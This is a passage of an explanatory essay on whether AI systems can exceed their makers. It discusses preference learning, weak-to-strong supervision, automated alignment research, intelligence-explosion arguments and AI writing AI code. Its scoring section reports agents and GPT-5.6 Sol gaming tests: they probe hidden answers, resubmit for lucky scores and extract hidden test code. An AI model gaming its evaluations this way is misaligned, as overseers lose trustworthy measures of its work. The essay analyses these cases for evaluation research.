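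Memory and cost also limited Samuel's program. It never looked more than twenty moves ahead because by then it had used up the memory for storing moves, and Samuel usually allowed it about 30 seconds a move to keep the cost down. A bigger computer would have raised both limits without any change in Samuel's intelligence.

These limits are real, and engineers constantly run into similar ones. But each comes from a particular choice that someone can change, often after a test reveals a problem. Defenders of the author-limit argument would do better to ask what happens when nobody can detect the problem.

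### Rewarding what nobody can demonstrate

A program can check a factorization or a proof, but no program can reliably check whether a business plan is wise or a summary is fair. For such work, companies train models on people's judgements. If people can't tell good work from excellent work, their judgements won't steer training towards the excellent work, and the system may stop improving at the highest level its judges can recognize.

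The judges don't have to be able to do the work themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games by showing people pairs of short clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers. It gave each moment of a clip a score, and the chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B depended on the clips' total scores, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>:

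P(A preferred) = exp(r<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(r<sub>A</sub>) + exp(r<sub>B</sub>))

If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. When a person chooses B, training brings the two totals closer together. Meanwhile, the robot uses reinforcement learning to get a high score from the reward model, which can rate millions of moments that no person has time to watch. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did.

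In the best-known example, people compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear how to write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand. The people comparing clips had to recognize a backflip, but they didn't have to know what forces the robot's joints needed.

On eight standard robot tasks, training on about 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. For most of these tasks, the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so the results depended little on the engineers' skill at judging.

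Some results support the defender. In the game Q*bert, a system trained on human judgements never got past the first level, possibly because people found the short clips confusing. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. Collecting new comparisons during training prevents much of this, as long as people can see what has gone wrong.

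But suppose a model writes two 300-page proofs in a field with no proof checker, and each contains an error that the judge can't find. She will probably prefer the one that reads better. Training on her choices will improve the model's prose but may not make its proofs more correct.

A reward model can become more accurate than a judge who makes random mistakes, because those mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, as in a vote among experts. But if the judge consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn that preference, and more of her comparisons won't correct it.

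### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Researchers can't yet study how people supervise a superintelligence, but they can have a weak model supervise a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

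Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor score of 60, a student score of 70 and a ceiling of 80, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60 and recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. With a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was not much weaker than they were, and almost nothing when it was very weak. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is discouraging because this task is the closest to training on human judgement.

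The gain is possible because the student already knows a lot from pretraining. As Burns and colleagues put it, the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge, not teach new capabilities. Clumsy labels can be enough to show which task is intended. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although the researchers had trained them all to imitate the labels. When a student was much larger than its supervisor and trained for too long, it began to copy the errors and its accuracy fell.

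One remedy is to give some weight to the student's own answer. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a 40% probability and the student assigns it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 40%, where it would answer "no". The researchers added a term that treats the student's favoured answer as certain. If that term counts for half, the target is midway between 40% and 100%, or 70%, and the student still answers "yes". For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term can also reinforce the student's confident mistakes, and it made some results worse.

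Mathematicians have since described cases in which a student is guaranteed to improve on its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.30 and the student's average squared disagreement with it is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The simplest version assumes that the student can represent the truth, so what it fails to copy from the supervisor tends to be error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses more on the limits, which it traces mainly to the weak model and the training objective, so a bad supervisor can still harm the student.

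Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4's pretraining text was full of human-level work, so the model already had human-level answers to draw on, but the text contained no examples of superhuman work. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people think, which may make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. The experiment refutes the claim that a student can never surpass a supervisor who makes mistakes, but it can't show how far a superhuman system would surpass a human supervisor.

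### AI agents as the researchers

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described nine AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of judgements about chat answers, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

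Some of that lead may not hold outside the test used to measure it. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they had many chances to fit their methods to that test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another did well on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

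The agents also learned from a verifier while they searched for ways to train models without one, because a program with access to the right answers scored every submission. Their success is good evidence that AI can outdo its own developers at research with a clear score, but much weaker evidence that it can do so at research where people have to judge whether the result is any good.

Later in the year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. The researchers chose ten ways in which models fail at this, including deceiving users, agreeing with whatever a user believes, and revealing private information. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce each failure in small models, and a separate program scored the results. The agents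 weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. It also uses the agents' best result from roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

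In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a weaker model can considerably improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least when the two are close in ability and on the ten failures audited. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world behaviour and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training.

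The paper version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind the defender of a judging limit has in mind.

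### When a system exploits the scoring

Both teams caught their agents cheating. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some agents worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked, which got the right labels but bypassed the question of how to learn from a weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, most of them because the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

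A flaw in the scoring can make it hard to tell how capable a system is. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

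METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
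|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change the result considerably. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three properly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 50% if the tester leaves out those four attempts. Depending on the rule, tasks of that length are therefore beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly on it.

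METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, but counting cheats as successes credits it with work it never did. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

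The cheating counts against the view that a system can't go beyond what its engineers can judge. Finding a hole in a test takes skill, though not the skill the designers wanted, and the hole is useful to the model because they overlooked it. If a company trained a model on a score with the same holes, it would reward the model for finding them, and the model could get better at that for a long time without getting better at honest programming. Samuel's reversed sign would also reward the wrong skill, but anyone who watched a few games would notice that the program was playing give-away checkers.

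### What human judgement limits

Human judgement limits a system's capability only in skills that the system can't learn any other way. A system can gain skills from pretraining, games, proof checkers and experiments without anyone judging its work, and people who couldn't have taught those skills may still be able to elicit them. For example, a model that has learned to write excellent code from automatic tests keeps that ability when it works for someone who can't follow the code.

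For some skills, human judgment may be the only source of training feedback. Suppose a company trains a model to advise on pension policy for the next fifty years and rewards whatever advice a panel of economists finds convincing, because nobody can wait fifty years for the results. If the economists all share a mistaken theory, the model may well learn to apply that theory skillfully, and its advice could then stop improving. This is the strongest case for the judging limit, and no experiment so far has ruled it out.

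People can raise even this limit by asking one model to criticize another's work or by dividing a large question into parts they can judge. A judge who would never have found the error in a 300-page proof may recognize it at once when someone points to the line. The limit also depends on the panel's ability rather than the programmers', so the company could raise it by appointing better economists, without hiring new engineers.

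The engineers' limits affect a system's reliability more than its abilities. A system can have an ability and still not use it dependably, because its training rewarded some wrong answers that looked right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed an automated review. It also describes a study in which experts rejected both of the papers an agent had produced. In both studies, the experts could still see what was wrong. Newer systems may do better, since the agent in the second study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10% on a test of scientific work where GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 65%.

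*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce a convincing body of work with errors that neither they nor people notice. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. People would then trust a system they shouldn't, which is worse than knowing they had failed to make it safe.

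Human judgement limits our knowledge most of all. Where there is no result to check, we may be unable to tell a system that has surpassed us from one that has only become more persuasive. That uncertainty doesn't favour the author-limit argument, because anyone who claims that training has stalled at what people can judge needs some way to recognize better work. METR faces a similar difficulty with bad behaviour. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because the model cheated openly enough for people to catch it. METR says it could become more worried if a later model cheats much less, because the usual tests before release can't show whether the model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

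## Does the limit change when the author is a team or another AI?

Arthur Samuel wrote his checkers program by himself, so it was clear whose intelligence was supposed to limit it. Hundreds of people may work on a modern AI system, using tools and ideas from others, and AI systems now do part of the work too. Anyone who says that a program can't exceed its author therefore has to specify who the author is.

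### Billions of brains

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that a human brain working alone "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself" (extracted in Mind Matters, *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, 2018). He calls this a purely empirical statement. Billions of people have lived and none has done it, so he concludes that it must be beyond one person in one lifetime.

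Almost none of those billions of people tried to design an intelligence, and before the 1940s nobody had an electronic computer to try with, so their lives don't count as billions of attempts. Someone could have used the same argument in 1968 to conclude that people would never walk on the Moon. A comment in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* similarly objects that this reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem.

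Chollet's conclusion is also narrower than the author-limit argument. He thinks superhuman AI may well arrive, but that "civilization as a whole" will create it, rather than any individual. He argues against an intelligence explosion. In his view, a superhuman AI would be no more able than a person to design something better than itself, so progress would remain slow and collective.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar position in his March 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang finds an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examines its assumptions. He too thinks that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilization. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, mostly agrees with him on this.

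One of Chiang's examples is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces programs twice as fast as the old one did, and then uses it to compile its own code. The new copy does the same job in half the time. But if she compiles the code again, she gets the same file, because the compiler still follows the same rules. Making it any faster takes a new idea about compiling.

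The example shows that a program doesn't keep improving just because someone applies it to itself, but it doesn't rule out a program finding the new idea. A compiler doesn't search for better ways to compile, but a program that tests changes to its own code and keeps the ones that help might find some.

### When a company is the author

A company with 1,000 engineers does as much work in a year as one person could in 25 forty-year careers. Its staff may include experts on chips, statistics and software who couldn't do one another's jobs, and they all rely on mathematics that other people worked out long ago. If the whole company counts as the author, a machine could match the company's best specialist in every subject without exceeding its author. No individual comes close to that, so such a machine might well qualify as a superintelligence.

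If the company's tools also count as part of the author, the limit rises whenever someone builds a better tool. The claim that a program can't exceed its author then sets no fixed limit, especially once the tools include other AI systems.

A defender could reply that a superintelligence would have to outdo the whole of civilization, and that no single system can. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argues that Chollet needs a general rule that when civilization has worked hard on a problem, no single system can get much further on its own. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess. In Go, AlphaGo Zero took three days to overtake all the knowledge people had built up over many centuries, without studying any human games.

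Yudkowsky also objects to judging what minds can do from the differences between people. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean no brain can. Human brains are all about the same size and run at about the same speed, so even a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann tells us little about what a brain a hundred times larger could do.

Large groups may also be easier to beat than their size suggests. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, with guidance from four masters. People can exchange ideas only by talking and writing, so a thousand of them don't think a thousand times as well as one. The game wasn't a clean test, though, because Kasparov later admitted reading the forum where his opponents discussed their plans.

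Go may be a poor guide to designing AI, because testing a new design for a large AI system can take weeks and a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky says he sees no sharp distinction between the two problems, and that there is no theorem establishing one. This is a good answer to someone who claims an AI can't improve on its own design, but it doesn't tell us how quickly an AI could do so.

### Von Neumann's threshold

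In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann described two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the one that built it. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of it, plus assembly instructions. The second is that living things descend from much simpler ancestors.

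By "complication" von Neumann meant how difficult the things are that a machine can do, and not how intricate it is. This is close to what capability means here, though he admitted that he had no exact definition. He resolved the contradiction by designing a machine on paper, with three main parts:

- A builds any machine whose description someone gives it on a tape.
- B copies tapes.
- C makes A build the machine, makes B copy the tape, and attaches the copy to the new machine.

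If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine builds another like itself and gives it a copy of the tape. B can copy the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need a further description inside it, and so on forever.

If the tape describes A, B, C and a further device, D, which the parent lacks, the parent builds a machine with all four parts. The offspring can do everything its parent could, plus whatever D does, and it can build more machines like itself.

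A machine too simple to follow such descriptions can make only things simpler than itself. Von Neumann thought there was a threshold, probably at millions of parts, above which machines could build others more complicated than themselves, and that the process could then become explosive. Later work has tried to make the threshold precise. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) proves, within its own theory, that machines in most cases produce offspring less capable of reproduction than themselves, but that a threshold exists.

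A person could write the design for D, or an accidental change to the tape could produce it and natural selection could keep it if it helped. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution needs, and that he considered mere self-copying trivial because crystals do it. His design refutes the idea that a maker must be more complicated than its product, but it doesn't show that a machine can think of a better design. Evolution shows that a better design can arise without anyone thinking of it, though slowly.

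### Good's argument and the rising limit

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, considered a machine that thinks of better designs. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's argument in *The Singularity* and sets out its steps. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people could. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that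 it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control (full wording reprinted by Gizmodo).

Good starts by assuming a machine that far surpasses people, which defenders of the author-limit argument say nobody can build. So his argument can't refute theirs by itself. But if even one such machine were built, by his reasoning it could design still better machines, and the limit would fail for those too.

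Suppose no author can produce a system more than 10% better than itself at designing AI. If the best human designers score 100, the best system they can build scores 110. If that system then designs the next one, the limit rises to 121, because it depends on the ability of the new author.

| System | Each is 10% better than its maker | The gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 100 | 100 |
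| 1st AI | 110 | 110 |
| 2nd AI | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3rd AI | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10th AI | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49th AI | Over 10,000 | 121.4 |

The author-limit argument holds only if the possible gain is zero at every step. If even a small gain is possible at each step, enough steps can produce superintelligence, unless the gains shrink quickly. In the last column, the gains shrink quickly and progress levels off about 21% above the human designers, even though every system is better than its maker.

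The gain has to be in the ability to design AI systems. Samuel's program played checkers better than Samuel, but it couldn't write programs, so it didn't raise the limit for the next programmer. Chalmers points out that the argument depends on some ability, such as programming, rather than on a single thing called intelligence. That ability has to help a system create others with more of it, and also bring improvements in the abilities people care about.

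### Do the gains shrink?

Chalmers calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He recognizes that it could fail and gives the halving gains in the table as an example. He adds that it needn't hold forever, since a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, could be enough for superintelligence.

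His evidence for it is thin. He mentions that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It also isn't clear that the difference was small, or that it was a difference in intelligence, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers.

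Thorstad argues that gains usually shrink because researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies greatly increased their spending to make up for an eighteenfold drop in research productivity. Thorstad says the decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

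Slow steps can also limit overall speed. A program that did nine-tenths of its work instantly and the rest at its old speed would run only ten times as fast. Improving AI may depend on chip factories and power stations, which nobody can suddenly start building thousands of times faster.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. But the usual chess scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

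Yudkowsky accepts that physics limits any growth, but says that this limit may be far above human intelligence, just as a supernova's heat is finite but still lethal. He also rejects Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially, citing the world economy as a counterexample.

The time each step takes matters as much as its size. If designing, training and testing a new AI takes six months, ten generations take five years. At 10% improvement per generation, a system that starts at the human level would then reach about 2.6 times that level. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. It finds such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, but also describes faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity.

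These objections are reasons to expect limits on how fast and how far AI might improve, but they do little to support the claim that a program can't exceed its author. Thorstad doesn't argue that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and he says diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

### AI systems that improve AI

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to suggest changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it and builds on the best. This is the selection Ashby described, but with guesses much better than random. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

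Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve made one part of the software that trains its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so an AI system slightly sped up the training of its own successors. The effect was small because training has many other parts. If each new version cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 versions.

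A computer can also discover the rule by which other systems learn. In reinforcement learning, this rule determines how rewards change a system's weights, and researchers usually design it by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues let a neural network produce the rule. Many game-playing systems learned by following the rule, and the researchers used gradient descent to adjust the network so that those systems would earn more reward.

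The rule discovered by training on 57 Atari games outperformed the best hand-designed rules on those games, and it also did well on games that weren't used to discover it. People chose the games, the rewards and the general form of the rule, but a machine did the authors' job of working out the rule itself, and did it better than people had.

AlphaEvolve and the discovered rule had a clear score to improve, as did the agents that outperformed human researchers in the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. None of these systems ran the whole cycle of deciding what kind of AI to build, building it and handing it the job of building the next one.

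### Writing code and choosing what to build

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's reports about its own product, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. People supervised the work that counted as led by Claude.

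The share of code that an AI writes is a poor measure of how much it decides. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns better if it sees easy examples first. She describes an experiment in two sentences, and Claude writes all 500 lines of code to run it. She still chose the question, and she will decide what the result means. If her idea is bad, Claude's code only helps her find that out sooner.

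Faster coding also speeds up research less than the figures might suggest. If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes it instant, the other 60% remains, and the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the work. Anthropic judges that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the company's rate of progress. This is compatible with Claude writing most of the code, since people may spend the time they save waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

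Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the study in which experts rejected both of an agent's papers. The agents started with the questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering. The experts had written those unpublished papers themselves. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they suggest that an agent can be good enough to carry out research before it is good enough to judge what is worth concluding.

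Choosing what to build is harder to learn from results, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and nobody finds out where the rejected directions would have led. But AI can sometimes do it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments did as well with their own directions as with human ideas, although people had picked the problems and the agents chose only how to solve them.
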